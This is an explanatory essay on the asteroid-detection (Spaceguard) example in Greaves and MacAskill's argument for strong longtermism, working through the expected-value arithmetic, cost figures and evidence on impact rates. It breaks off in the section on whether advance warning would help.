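# The asteroid-detection (Spaceguard) example in Greaves and MacAskill's case for strong longtermism

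## What is the asteroid example, and what is it meant to show?

The Spaceguard Survey is a NASA-led search for near-Earth asteroids, mainly those a kilometre or more across. In *The case for strong longtermism* (2021), the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill estimate that every $100 spent on the survey saved about 500 million lives on average, counting people who do not exist yet. Handing out malaria bednets, one of the cheapest well-tested ways to save lives now, saves about 0.025 lives for the same money.

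The figure of 500 million lives saved by NASA's telescopes comes from multiplying a tiny reduction in the chance of human extinction by the enormous number of people who might live if humanity survives. It is not a count of identifiable people. Greaves and MacAskill use the figure to support a thesis in moral philosophy, and the example makes little sense without that thesis, so this section explains the thesis first.

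### The thesis

Longtermism is the view that we should be particularly concerned with making the far future go well. Strong longtermism holds that nothing about our actions today matters more than their effect on the far future. Here, the "far future" means everything from about 100 years after the decision onwards, and the near future is the time before that.

Greaves and MacAskill defend one version of the view about what we ought to do and another about how good our options are. The asteroid example belongs to the version about goodness, which they call axiological strong longtermism, or ASL (axiology is the theory of what makes outcomes better or worse). ASL makes two claims about the most important decisions people face today:

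- (i) Any option that is close to the best overall is also close to the best for the far future.
- (ii) Any option that is close to the best overall does much more good in the far future than in the near future.

Greaves and MacAskill consider a society choosing how to spend money on any cause it likes, an individual donor making the same choice, and a person choosing a career. They measure the benefit of an option against a status quo in which the money goes to waste, and they judge it on the information available at the time of the decision. Axiological strong longtermism (ASL) only compares options, so someone who accepts it can still think that bednets do a great deal of good.

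To reach ASL, Greaves and MacAskill go through an intermediate claim, the "benefit ratio". It states that the best attainable far-future benefit is many times the best attainable near-future benefit, where the far-future option must do no net harm in the near future. They prove in an appendix that ASL follows, with one restriction, and a small example gives the idea. Suppose that the most good any option can do in the near future is 1 unit, and the most good any option can do in the far future is 100 units. The best option overall is then worth at least 100. Now take any option within 10% of the best. It is worth at least 90 in total, and at most 1 of those units can come from the near future, so at least 89 must come from the far future. That makes the option close to the best for the far future, which is clause (i), and it makes the far-future part at least 89 times the near-future part,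 which is clause (ii). (The restriction is that clause (i) follows only after one sets aside options that do net harm in the near future. Greaves and MacAskill regard this as innocuous.)

Using the benefit ratio means Greaves and MacAskill have much less to prove. They need only an upper bound on near-future good and one option whose far-future good is well above it. They do not have to survey everything a society could do for the far future, or find the best thing it could do. They base the upper bound on bednets, and asteroid detection is their first candidate for the option.

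### The ceiling: bednets

Both sides of the comparison use expected value, the average of an action's possible results, weighted by their probabilities. A one in a thousand chance of saving 5,000 people has an expected value of five lives, the same as saving five people for certain. Greaves and MacAskill also initially assume that the value of an outcome is the total welfare of everyone who ever lives. They argue later in the paper that the conclusion still holds without most of these assumptions, though they allow that it may depend on how very small probabilities are treated.

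Greaves and MacAskill use an estimate from GiveWell, an organisation that evaluates charities, that insecticide-treated bednets save a life for around $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. They call this a rough upper bound on the good that money can do in the near future. They concede that some more speculative project might do better in the short run, they leave out work on behalf of farmed animals to avoid comparing species, and they ignore any effects bednets have on later centuries. They also assume that the cost per life would stay the same even if a society spent very large sums.

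How much this roughness matters depends on which Spaceguard estimate the bednet figure is compared with. If Spaceguard saves 500 million lives per $100, it comes out ahead even if the bednet figure is a million times too low. But Greaves and MacAskill also use much smaller estimates of the number of future lives, and on the smallest of these Spaceguard saves 0.05 lives per $100, only twice the bednet figure. In that case, a modest correction to the bednet figure could put bednets ahead.

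### The floor: how many people are still to come?

The other side of the comparison requires estimating how many people will live in the future, which depends on how long humanity will last and how large the population will be during that time.

Evidence about how long humanity might last comes partly from our own past. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, reasoned that a species that has survived for 200,000 years is unlikely to face a high natural risk of extinction. They put the annual risk from natural causes at probably less than one in 87,000. If natural causes were the only danger, humanity's expected future would be at least 87,000 years. Other mammal species last between half a million and six million years on average, which suggests roughly a million years for humanity. The Earth should remain habitable for about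 a billion years. The United Nations projects that the population will plateau at around 11 billion people by 2100.

Greaves and MacAskill then consider six scenarios from Newberry (2021), *How many lives does the future hold?*, a technical report for Oxford's Global Priorities Institute. In these scenarios, "digital life" means conscious software whose moral status is at least comparable to ours.

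| Scenario | Duration (centuries) | Lives per century | Future lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth only | 10^4 | 10^10 | 10^14 |
| Earth only, with digital life | 10^4 | 10^14 | 10^18 |
| Solar System | 10^8 | 10^19 | 10^27 |
| Solar System, with digital life | 10^7 | 10^23 | 10^30 |
| Milky Way | 10^11 | 10^25 | 10^36 |
| Milky Way, with digital life | 10^11 | 10^34 | 10^45 |

The estimates of the number of future lives range from 10^14 to 10^45, so the expected number depends mostly on the largest scenario that a person is not prepared to rule out. Even a 0.01% credence in the Milky Way scenario without digital life adds 10^32 expected lives, far more than all the Earthbound scenarios contribute. A 50% chance that there will be no future people at all has much less effect, since it only halves the expected number.

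Greaves and MacAskill conclude that any reasonable estimate of the expected number of future lives is at least 10^24, which they adopt as their main estimate. This is far below what most of the table would suggest, since a credence of one in a thousand in the Solar System scenario without digital life is enough to reach it. They worry that the whole case might then rest on tiny credences in speculative futures, so they also run every calculation with two smaller estimates. The low estimate, 10^18, corresponds to a credence of one in a billion in the same Solar System scenario and no credence in digital life or wider settlement. The restricted estimate, 10^14, is the first row of the table, with no credence in anything larger. Even this estimate is not pessimistic, since it amounts to a million more years at ten billion lives per century.

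### Washing out

The vast size of the future supports the argument only if we can foreseeably affect that future. Far-future effects are generally harder to predict than near-future ones, and perhaps the expected difference between two actions shrinks over time, so quickly that most of it falls within the first century. Greaves and MacAskill call this the washing-out hypothesis. If it holds for a society's spending decisions, both the benefit ratio and ASL fail. In the September 2019 version of *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, they described it as the most serious objection to their view.

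The hypothesis concerns the effects we can expect our actions to have. Their actual effects plainly do not wash out. Crossing the road a minute later can change who meets whom, and hence which people ever exist, for the rest of history. But we have no idea whether these changes will be good or bad, so they give us no reason to cross now instead of later. The objection is that nearly all our influence on the distant future may be unpredictable in this way.

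Greaves and MacAskill accept that washing out is true of some decisions, but they describe a kind of situation in which it would be false. It involves persistent states. A persistent state is a set of conditions the world could be in at a given moment, such that once the world is in that set, it can be expected to stay there for an extremely long time. In the situation they describe, there are two persistent states, one much better than the other, and the world might settle into either in the foreseeable future. If something we do now changes the odds, the effect lasts as long as the states do.

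Extinction is an almost perfect example of a persistent state, as humanity would have next to no chance of evolving a second time. Survival is a weaker example because humanity could survive one danger and succumb to another soon afterwards, so the claim that survival persists depends on the long expected durations in the previous section. If both states persist, and if future lives are on average well worth living, then very small changes in the odds of extinction matter a great deal. Cutting the near-term risk by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth a million lives on the restricted estimate and ten quadrillion (10^16) on the main one.

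What makes the reply attractive is how little long-range forecasting it demands. Nobody has to predict the politics or technology of the year 10,000. One has to know roughly how likely a large asteroid is to strike in the next hundred years and whether advance warning would help, and then the persistence of the two states carries the effect forward. (One also has to know roughly how long survival would last, which is the harder part.)

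### Why asteroids?

Greaves and MacAskill call asteroid detection and deflection a "relatively robust example" and count asteroid defence among the more easily quantified ways to reduce extinction risk, but they say it is far from the most significant. The charitable funder Open Philanthropy had earlier made a similar observation in *asteroid detection* (2013), a short report on whether the cause deserved funding. Its staff called asteroid risk "extremely quantifiable" compared with dangers such as nuclear war, because scientists can estimate how many near-Earth asteroids there are and keep count of those they have found.

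For comparison, on their main estimate, Greaves and MacAskill say that $100 spent on strengthening health systems against pandemics would yield 200 million lives, and that $100 spent on reducing the risks of artificial superintelligence would yield one trillion. The pandemic estimate uses risk and cost figures from Millett and Snyder-Beattie's *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (2017). For superintelligence, they admit that no hard quantitative evidence exists.

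The asteroid example has the best data but not the largest payoff. Much of its value to the argument is that a reader who distrusts the trillion figure can still consider the asteroid one. A flaw in the asteroid calculation would not refute strong longtermism, but it would leave the thesis dependent on less certain estimates.

### Where the calculation came from

Asteroids had been the worked example in this area for over a decade before Greaves and MacAskill used Spaceguard. Matheny (2007), in *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction*, argued that preventing even very improbable extinction events could have a high expected value, because it preserves all the human lives that would follow. As an illustration, Matheny estimated the cost of a hypothetical programme to detect near-Earth asteroids over the coming century and deflect any that threatened to hit us.

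The first version of Greaves and MacAskill's paper, circulated in September 2019, cites Matheny's estimate that $20 billion of asteroid defence would save 8 billion life-years in expectation, or $2.50 per life-year. At fifty years per life, that is $125 per life, about a thirtieth of the cost with bednets. Greaves and MacAskill presented this as an extreme lower bound on what well-directed work against extinction could achieve, and they expected better opportunities in artificial intelligence and synthetic biology. Their section on extinction risk contains no calculation for Spaceguard. The 2019 version also calls persistent states "attractor states" and works on the assumption of at least 10^15 future people, which is ten times the later restricted estimate and a billionth of the later main one.

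Greaves and MacAskill added the Spaceguard calculation in the June 2021 version of their paper. It draws on a second technical report, *How cost-effective are efforts to detect near-Earth-objects?* (Newberry 2021), which updates Matheny's work and examines searches that astronomers had actually carried out instead of an imagined programme. Like Greaves and MacAskill, Newberry was responding to the suspicion that nothing we do today could predictably affect the very long term, and offered asteroid detection as a counterexample.

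MacAskill later discussed Spaceguard for a wider audience in *What We Owe the Future* (2022). His adapted excerpt from the book opens with a passage from Arthur C. Clarke's novel *Rendezvous with Rama* in which an asteroid strikes Europe in 2077. The real survey took its name from the novel. The academic paper became chapter 2 of Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad's *Essays on Longtermism* (2025), an open-access volume from Oxford University Press with contributions from both supporters and critics of longtermism.

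## How is the number of lives per $100 worked out?

The estimate of 500 million lives per $100 takes a few lines of arithmetic. Greaves and MacAskill give most of the inputs, but the chance that a 10 km asteroid hits the Earth in a given century has to come from Newberry's technical report. Newberry uses some of the same inputs but a much higher cost for the survey, and estimates fewer lives per $100.

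### The past survey

A survey saves lives only if it finds an asteroid that is going to hit us, which would give us a chance to do something about it. Newberry therefore asks how much we would have been willing to pay, before the survey, to learn what it would find. If it finds nothing, he takes the benefit to be close to zero. That was always by far the more likely result, and it is the one we got, but the survey still has value on this way of counting because it could have found an asteroid on a collision course.

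The calculation for the past survey then has four steps:

1. The chance that an asteroid at least 10 km across hits the Earth in a century is about 1 in 1.5 million. This is the historical average, and it leaves out anything the survey itself discovered.
2. Greaves and MacAskill assume that such an impact has a 1% chance of wiping out humanity. The chance of extinction by asteroid in a century is then 1 in 150 million.
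3. They assume that advance warning would cut this risk by a proportional 5%, meaning that the 1% would fall to 0.95%. Warning might let us deflect the asteroid, or at least prepare bunkers and food stockpiles. The survey therefore reduced the chance of extinction by about 1 in 3 billion.
4. The survey had cost $71 million by 2012, which is 710,000 lots of $100. Dividing 1 in 3 billion by 710,000 gives a reduction of 4.7 × 10^-16 per $100.

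Greaves and MacAskill round the last figure to 5 × 10^-16. They multiply this by the expected number of future people, which is 10^24 on their main estimate, to get 500 million lives.

The $71 million pays for detection only. Deflecting an asteroid or stocking bunkers would cost far more, but nobody has to pay for that unless an asteroid turns out to be on its way, and at odds of 1 in 1.5 million even a very large bill adds little to the expected cost. (A trillion-dollar deflection effort would add less than $1 million.)

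On the restricted estimate of 10^14 (a hundred trillion) future lives, the survey as a whole had a 1 in 3 billion chance of saving all of them. That is about 33,000 lives saved in expectation, at roughly $2,100 per life, compared with $4,000 for bednets.

### Further detection

Money spent on asteroids now buys less, because astronomers have already found most of the large ones. Greaves and MacAskill put the remaining risk of a 10 km impact in the next hundred years at 1 in 150 million, a hundred times lower than the historical average. They put the cost of finding any remaining asteroids of that size, with near-certainty, at no more than a further $1.2 billion. (The 1 in 150 million here is the chance of a collision. It happens to equal the chance of extinction in step 2 above, which is easy to trip over.)

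Using the same 1% and 5% figures, further detection reduces extinction risk by about 2.8 × 10^-19 per $100. This is around 1,700 times less than the past survey achieved, because the risk is a hundred times smaller and the cost is about seventeen times larger.

| Expected future lives | Past survey, lives per $100 | Further detection, lives per $100 | Bednets, lives per $100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 (main) | 500 million | 300,000 | 0.025 |
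| 10^18 (low) | 500 | 0.3 | 0.025 |
| 10^14 (restricted) | 0.05 | 0.00003 | 0.025 |

The past survey does better than bednets in every row. Further detection does better on the main estimate, and about eleven times better on the low estimate. On the restricted estimate it does about 900 times worse than bednets, and Greaves and MacAskill accept that this example does not support strong longtermism on that estimate.

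Strong longtermism is a thesis about the decisions people face now. The numbers for further detection matter more to it than those for the past survey, because a society can still choose whether to fund further detection.

### How many future people does the argument need?

The three estimates of future lives are far apart, and a reader may not want to adopt any of them. The reader can instead calculate how many future people there would have to be for asteroid detection to do exactly as well as bednets. This equals the 0.025 lives that bednets save per $100, divided by the reduction in extinction risk per $100 spent on asteroid detection.

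For the past survey, the break-even number is about 5 × 10^13 expected lives, half the restricted estimate. At ten billion lives per century, humanity would have to last around 530,000 more years to reach that number, which is at the bottom of the range for how long an average mammal species lasts.

Further detection breaks even with bednets at about 9 × 10^16 expected future lives. At ten billion lives per century, that would take 900 million years, close to the billion or so years that Earth should stay habitable. A reader who expects humanity to last only a few million more years, and only on Earth, should prefer bednets. But Newberry's scenario of settlement across the Solar System contains 10^27 lives, so a credence of about one in eleven billion in that scenario is enough to reach the break-even number.

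Greaves and MacAskill's benefit ratio requires the far-future benefit to be many times larger than the near-future one, so breaking even is not quite enough. If "many times" means ten, the threshold is 5 × 10^14 expected lives for the past survey, five times the restricted estimate, and 9 × 10^17 for further detection, just under the low estimate.

Because the calculation multiplies its inputs together, an error in any one of them changes the result by the same factor. If a 10 km impact has a 0.1% chance of causing extinction instead of 1%, for example, both break-even numbers rise by a factor of ten. The main estimate would still exceed them after many such increases, but the restricted estimate would fall short after just one.

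### Newberry's formula and his two cases

Newberry sets out the calculation the other way up, in dollars per life instead of lives per $100:

cost per life = cost / (P × D × A)

Here P is the probability of an impact in the next century, D is the expected number of deaths it would cause, and A is the chance that advance warning prevents the damage. He sets A at 5% throughout and calls it a placeholder.

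Newberry applies the formula to two kinds of asteroid. The larger kind, 10 km or more across, is the one Greaves and MacAskill use. P is 1 in 1.5 million, and D is 1% of the human future, or 10^12 lives if humanity stays on Earth and has 10^14 lives ahead of it. These inputs match the restricted estimate above, but he divides by a total cost of $600 million instead of $71 million and gets $18,000 per life. That is four and a half times the price of saving a life with bednets, so on the restricted estimate, whether asteroid detection saves lives more cheaply than bednets depends on which cost figure is used.

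If Newberry instead assumes that humanity spreads through the Solar System, $1 saves around 500 million lives. This is similar to Greaves and MacAskill's headline figure, which is per $100, but only by coincidence. Newberry assumes a thousand times as many future lives and a cost about eight times as high.

Newberry's other case concerns asteroids between 1 km and 10 km across, and it leaves out future generations. These impacts are much more common, with a probability of about 1 in 5,000 per century. Following a 1992 NASA report, he assumes that one could kill a quarter of the world's population, or 1.9 billion people. Multiplying by 1 in 5,000 gives 380,000 expected deaths. With a 5% chance of averting them, the survey saves about 19,000 lives in expectation. At a cost of $600 million, this comes to $31,600 per life.

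The table gives figures for both cases at each cost. The $71 million figures combine Greaves and MacAskill's cost with Newberry's other inputs.

| Case | Expected lives saved | Cost per life at $600 million | Cost per life at $71 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 km or more, 10^14 future lives | 33,000 | $18,000 | $2,100 |
| 1–10 km, deaths from the impact only | 19,000 | $31,600 | $3,700 |

At $71 million, the survey saves roughly as many lives per dollar as bednets, counting only near-term deaths. Someone who gives no weight to people in the distant future could therefore think it worth funding. This strengthens the case for asteroid detection but makes it a weaker example for longtermism, at least on the restricted estimate, where the far-future benefit (33,000 lives) is less than twice the near-term benefit (19,000). On the main estimate, the far-future benefit is about 3 × 10^14 lives,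 so the near-term deaths make no difference.

The survey also only narrowly matches bednets. The calculation assumes the survey removed the whole risk from the asteroids it was looking for, although by 2012 it had tracked only a little over 90% of those a kilometre or more across. Counting only 90% of the benefit raises the cost to about $4,150 per life, slightly worse than bednets.

Newberry treats the 1–10 km case as a robust lower bound on the survey's cost-effectiveness, because everyone agrees that a 1 km asteroid would do terrible damage. He calls the extinction case only a "tentative upper bound", because there is no such agreement that even a very large asteroid could wipe out humanity. Greaves and MacAskill use his 1% and 5%, describe them as fairly conservative, and say the survey reduced extinction risk by "at least" the resulting amount. This is hard to reconcile with Newberry's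 upper bound, which allows for the possibility that the true risk of extinction is negligible, although he too writes "at least 1%" and "at least 5%".

### $71 million or $600 million?

Newberry reports that the programme had cost around $70 million as of 2013 and that, using more recent figures, a reasonable total to date is around $600 million. He warns that the $70 million figure may not capture all the relevant costs.

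There is a decent argument for using the lower figure in the extinction case. According to Greaves and MacAskill, by 2012 the survey had tracked all asteroids of 10 km or more over 99% of the sky. The later half a billion dollars can have done little to reduce the risk from asteroids of that size, so it seems unfair to count the whole sum as the cost of a benefit that the first $71 million had mostly secured. The argument fails if the $71 million leaves out much of the cost of the early work.

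The cost figure would not have to leave out very much to change the comparison with bednets. On the restricted estimate, the survey beats bednets if it cost less than about $133 million (33,000 lives at $4,000 each). The near-term case beats bednets only below about $76 million. Neither limit matters on the main or low estimates, because even at $600 million the past survey would still save around 56 million lives per $100 on the main estimate and 56 on the low one.

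Newberry extrapolated the $1.2 billion cost of further detection from the costs to date in the longer spending record, which is also the source of his $600 million figure. Greaves and MacAskill therefore pair the lower of the two costs for past work with a future cost based on the higher one. This makes the drop in lives per $100 from past to future work look steeper than it would if both costs came from the same record.

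### Newberry's figure for future work

Newberry also estimates that further asteroid detection would cost just under $1,800 per life in the extinction case. That would make it better value than bednets even if humanity never leaves the Earth. Greaves and MacAskill's calculation, which uses the same 10^14 lives and the same $1.2 billion, comes to $3.6 million per life.

The factor-of-2,000 gap comes entirely from two probabilities that Newberry applies to the past survey but not to future work: the 1% chance that an impact causes extinction and the 5% chance that warning helps. For future work, he multiplies 1 in 150 million by 10^14 lives, gets about 670,000 expected deaths, and divides the cost by that number. This omission makes his results inconsistent. Future work costs twice as much as the past survey and addresses a risk a hundred times smaller, so it should cost 200 times as much per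 life, but his figures put it at a tenth as much.

Newberry probably leaves out the 1% because he describes the 1 in 150 million as the chance of an impact "leading to human extinction", in which case applying the 1% would count the same uncertainty twice. Greaves and MacAskill describe it as the chance of a collision. All three took the number from Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020), and the collision reading fits better because Newberry himself treats the matching figure for an average century, 1 in 1.5 million, as a collision risk.

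Even on Newberry's reading, the 5% should still apply, which would make the cost $36,000 per life. He seems to have left it out because further searching could in theory bring the remaining risk close to zero. But it would do so mainly by showing that no asteroid is coming, which doesn't save any lives.

Newberry's estimate for future work on 1–10 km asteroids, $75,000 per life, also omits the 5%. Including it raises the estimate to about $1.5 million. Both corrected figures are far above the cost of saving a life with bednets, but below the roughly $9 million that he says governments commonly place on a statistical life. He labels the report a working draft that "likely contains errors", and Greaves and MacAskill did not repeat this error in their paper.

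### Two figures from David Thorstad

The philosopher David Thorstad, a critic of strong longtermism, discusses the Spaceguard estimate in two papers, and each contains a cost per life that does not match its inputs.

Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, reports that Greaves and MacAskill put the expected cost of early asteroid detection at "just fourteen cents per life saved". The same figure appears in *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* on his blog, Reflective altruism. Greaves and MacAskill give no such number. Dividing $70 million, the approximate cost of the whole survey, by 500 million lives gives exactly fourteen cents, but the 500 million lives are for each $100 spent. On the main estimate, a life therefore costs $100 divided by 500 million, or 0.00002 cents, so fourteen cents is too high by a factor of 700,000.

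The slip makes the position he is criticising look weaker than it is. Fourteen cents happens to be quite close to the answer on the low estimate of 10^18 lives, which is about twenty cents.

The other figure is Thorstad's own estimate, in *The scope of longtermism* (2021), that the survey cost about $7 per expected future life. His inputs are a cost of $70 million, an impact by an asteroid of more than 1 km about once in every 6,000 centuries, a one in a million chance that such an impact causes extinction, and 10^13 future lives, which is the most conservative estimate. A footnote says that he multiplied the number of lives by both probabilities and compared the result with the cost.

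Those inputs give $42,000 per life, not $7. The $7 figure comes from multiplying ten trillion lives by one in a million, which gives ten million lives, and dividing $70 million by that. This omits the 1 in 6,000 chance of an impact, which reduces the expected lives to about 1,700. The $7 figure is still in the manuscript that the *Australasian Journal of Philosophy* accepted. Thorstad adds there that even a one in a thousand chance of preparing successfully would bring the cost only to $7,000 per life, but including the chance of an impact makes it $42 million.

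This error favours longtermism, and it matters somewhat to his argument because he offers Spaceguard as a case where the longtermist may well be right. He compares several dollars per life for the survey with several thousand for the best short-term programmes. For a future of 10^13 lives, the corrected figure for the survey is $42,000 per life, so the short-term programmes are cheaper. At 10^14 lives the two are roughly equal, since his inputs give $4,200 per life for the survey even if warning always averts extinction. The survey is cheaper only if the future is larger than that. His estimates of the number of future lives run up to 10^55, so for most of that range the correction doesn't change which option is cheaper.

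## Are the assumptions about asteroids sound?

Greaves and MacAskill's calculation uses the cost of the survey, the rate at which large asteroids hit the Earth, and two guesses about how we would fare if one did. The impact rate is well supported, and the cost is about right for what it covers, but there is very little evidence for the two guesses. The survey also can't be credited with finding the very largest asteroids, because astronomers had already found them before it began.

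### The survey that took place

The Spaceguard Survey was first planned as a larger project. Morrison (1992), in *The Spaceguard Survey*, reported the conclusions of a NASA workshop requested by the US Congress. Astronomers then knew of 128 asteroids that could eventually hit the Earth, and had found fewer than 10% of the roughly 2,000 thought to be over 1 km across. The workshop proposed six new telescopes and expected them to find about 90% of the large, potentially hazardous asteroids in 25 years. The project would cost about $50 million for construction and $10–15 million a year after that, or $300–425 million over the 25 years, and NASA would share the cost with other countries.

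Nobody built the six telescopes. In July 1994, as pieces of Comet Shoemaker-Levy 9 were crashing into Jupiter, a House committee told NASA to catalogue the large asteroids and comets within ten years. In response, Shoemaker, Boyarchuk and colleagues proposed a cheaper plan in *The Near-Earth Objects Survey Workgroup Report* (1995), which reused existing telescopes and relied on better digital detectors. NASA was then spending about $1 million a year on searches, and they warned that at that pace it would take until the middle of the 21st century to find 90% of the objects over 1 km.

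Yeomans (2013), who managed NASA's Near-Earth Object Program Office, told Congress that the agency had announced the 90% goal in May 1998. The deadline was 2008. NASA was close to the goal by 2009, according to the National Research Council's *Defending Planet Earth* (2010), and met it at the end of 2010.

Greaves and MacAskill say the survey started in 1996, but Bolden (2013) dated the search programme to 1998 in *Prepared Statement By NASA Administrator Bolden at a House Hearing*. The difference hardly affects the arithmetic, since two more years of searching at the old rate of spending cost only a couple of million dollars.

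### What the $71 million covers

Newberry took his figure of about $70 million from a 2011 paper on NASA's WISE space telescope and from the 2013 hearing. Neither Bolden's nor Yeomans's written statement to that hearing contains a total, but NASA's budgets allow a rough reconstruction. Dreier (2019), in *How NASA's Planetary Defense Budget Grew By More Than 4000%*, lists spending that totals $41 million for 2008 to 2012. In the ten years before that, NASA spent between $3 million and $5 million a year; the NASA Office of Inspector General (2014) gives $4 million a year from 2002. The total by 2012 is therefore between $71 million and $91 million, so Greaves and MacAskill's figure is believable, though at the low end, as the total for one NASA budget line.

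That budget line leaves out a lot of spending that supported the searches. The searches used telescopes and detectors that the US Air Force had paid for, and Shoemaker and colleagues explicitly excluded the cost of Air Force participation from their plan. Astronomers also refined orbits with the National Science Foundation's radar at Arecibo. WISE, a spacecraft NASA had built for astrophysics, discovered 129 near-Earth asteroids, and search budgets of $6–8 million a year clearly didn't cover its cost.

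These costs should count to the extent that the equipment would otherwise have been useful. Society loses almost nothing when a survey borrows a little-used telescope, but it does lose something when the survey takes nights away from other astronomers. About $60 million in omitted costs would be enough to make bednets the better buy on the restricted estimate.

Newberry's higher total of $600 million overstates the cost of detection. Dreier records $485 million of planetary defence spending from 2008 to 2019, but about $160 million of that went on DART, a test of deflection. Subtracting DART and adding roughly $40 million for the years before 2008 gives about $360 million spent on detection by 2019. On the restricted estimate, that lowers the survey's cost per life from Newberry's $18,000 to around $11,000.

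### How often a 10 km asteroid hits

Scientists estimate impact rates by counting craters and by counting asteroids. The Moon keeps its craters for billions of years, so the number of craters on a surface of known age gives an average rate. The second method multiplies the number of near-Earth asteroids by the chance that a single asteroid hits the Earth in a given year. In one comparison, *NEOMOD 2* (2023), a model of the near-Earth population, puts this chance at 1.5 in a billion.

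There are about 920 near-Earth asteroids over 1 km, so one should hit the Earth about every 720,000 years. Yeomans gave Congress a figure of 700,000 years. That is about 1 in 7,000 per century, a little below the 1 in 5,000 that Newberry uses. Such rates are still accurate only to within a factor of a few. *Placing the Near-Earth Object Impact Probability in Context* (2025) describes a simulation of five million objects in which three hit the Earth, which implies a chance of 4 in a billion per object per year. With so few hits, one more or one fewer would change the estimate by a third.

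The assumed rate for 10 km asteroids, 1 in 1.5 million per century, means one impact every 150 million years. Based on the *NEOMOD 2* figure, four or five asteroids of that size would produce this rate. Astronomers know of about four: Ganymed, Eros, Don Quixote and Eric. The match is reassuring, but four objects are too few to give a precise average.

Astronomers use repeat sightings to help estimate how many large asteroids they have missed. If nearly every large asteroid that a telescope picks up is already in the catalogue, there can't be many left outside it. According to NASA's *Near-Earth Asteroids as of August 2025* (2025), astronomers had found 874 asteroids over 1 km and had about 50 still to find. The method could fail if the missing asteroids followed very different orbits from the known ones, but *Placing the Near-Earth Object Impact Probability in Context* reports no sign of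 such a hidden population.

### Who found the largest asteroids?

Astronomers discovered all four of these asteroids before the Spaceguard Survey started. Eros was the first near-Earth asteroid found, according to ESA's *Newsletter February 2026* (2026), and Yeomans told SciTechDaily that the first discovery came in 1898. Ganymed, the largest, followed in 1924, according to Astronoo. Astronomers found Don Quixote in 1983 and Eric in 1990. All four currently stay outside the Earth's orbit.

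The workshop's participants knew that the search for the largest objects was well advanced. *The Near-Earth-Object Population*, a chapter of the 1992 report, records the belief that astronomers had found every Earth-crossing asteroid above a certain brightness. Brightness depends on colour as well as size, so this cutoff corresponded to a diameter of 7 km for pale asteroids and 14 km for dark ones. The largest known Earth-crossers were about 8 km across. If so, an asteroid of 10 km or more could still be undiscovered only if it was dark and less than 14 km across.

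This matters because Newberry, and Greaves and MacAskill after him, count the whole long-run risk of 1 in 1.5 million toward the survey's benefit. But that figure doesn't reflect what astronomers had already learned by 1992, which wasn't a benefit of the survey.

Under the workshop's model of the population, about 70% of asteroids over 10 km are smaller than 14 km. The workshop thought that most asteroids were dark. If two-thirds were, then at most about half of the risk from asteroids over 10 km had yet to be ruled out when the survey began. Halving the benefit as a rough correction lowers the survey's value to about 0.023 lives saved per $100 on the restricted estimate, just below bednets, but still leaves it above 200 million on the main estimate.

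However, Greaves and MacAskill may understate the survey's benefit by giving no weight to extinction caused by asteroids between 1 km and 7 km. Finding these asteroids, most of which were unknown in 1992, was the survey's main achievement. Impacts in the 1–10 km range are about 300 times as frequent as larger ones, so if such an impact had even a 1 in 30,000 chance of ending humanity, this class would contribute as much extinction risk as the 10 km class. If the chance is one in a million, as Thorstad assumes, it would contribute only about 3% as much.

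The hundredfold drop in the remaining risk, to 1 in 150 million per century, looks like a simple allowance for the 1% of the sky that the survey hadn't covered. If there are four or five asteroids of 10 km or more, the expected number still undiscovered is about 0.04, so there are probably none left to find.

### Comets

That conclusion covers only asteroids. Long-period comets, which take more than 200 years to orbit the Sun, spend nearly all their time too far away to see, so astronomers can't catalogue them in advance and have to detect each one on its way in.

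Estimates of the danger from comets vary widely. The 1992 workshop attributed about a quarter of the total hazard to long-period comets, and Shoemaker and colleagues thought that comets of all kinds might cross the Earth's path 10% to 40% as often as asteroids. Open Philanthropy relied on a 2003 NASA study that put the threat at only 1% of that from asteroids. However, the same study pointed out that asteroids become rare very quickly above 2 km, more quickly than comets do, and that long-period comets may be responsible for most extinction-level impacts. (The nucleus of Halley's Comet, for example, is about 10 km across.)

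The crater record doesn't separate asteroid impacts from comet impacts, so a rate based on craters includes both. The rate based on counting asteroids is about the same, which suggests that comets don't inflate the 1 in 1.5 million estimate by much. But comets do change the estimate of the remaining danger. Even if 10 km comets hit only 1% as often as asteroids of that size have in the past, they now pose as much risk as all the undiscovered asteroids, and if they hit 25% as often, they pose 25 times as much.

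The survey did little about long-period comets. In the workshop's simulations, its proposed network would have given three months' warning of only 35% of those over 1 km, or 77% if the telescopes covered the entire dark sky. Three months would also leave very little time to prepare.

### Would a 10 km impact kill everyone?

The main evidence for Newberry's 1% chance of extinction is the Chicxulub impact, which ended the age of the dinosaurs and wiped out about 75% of species. He doesn't derive the figure from a model of the climate or the food supply. Dust, soot and sulphur from an impact that size would block sunlight around the world, and harvests would fail. Humans are large land animals, the kind that fared worst after Chicxulub, and most of us depend on crops, fuel and transport that might all fail together.

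On the other hand, some mammals and birds survived Chicxulub without the grain stores, fishing fleets and greenhouses that humans have. Newberry notes that humans also live in an extraordinary range of environments and have technology that might help. Extinction would also require everyone to die. If 99.999% of the present population died, about 80,000 people would still be alive. They might die out later or never rebuild, which for the longtermist could be nearly as bad, but either claim would need its own evidence.

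A reader could reasonably put the chance at 0.01% or at 10%, and neither the fossil record nor Newberry's report rules out either figure. The National Research Council, as quoted by Open Philanthropy, found no known link between extinctions and the craters left by 1 km asteroids, which is some reason to keep the figure for smaller impacts very low. It also warned that modern civilisation is probably much more fragile than the species.

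Scientists have also revised down the number of deaths they expect from impacts that fall short of extinction. Newberry's inputs for 1–10 km asteroids, which date from 1992, imply about 3,800 deaths a year on average. Open Philanthropy's notes include a later estimate of about 1,000 a year, because there turned out to be fewer large asteroids and because it seemed to take a bigger one to cause a global disaster. In 2012, the astronomer Alan Harris estimated that the figure before the surveys was 250 a year. These lower estimates weaken the near-term case for the $71 million survey. It would cost about $3,700 per life saved on Newberry's inputs, but about $14,000 if the figure is 1,000 deaths a year and $56,000 if it is 250, and bednets are clearly cheaper than either of those.

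### Would a warning help?

The 5% figure for the value of a warning is only a placeholder because, as Newberry explains, the evidence is poor and no one has ever averted an asteroid impact.

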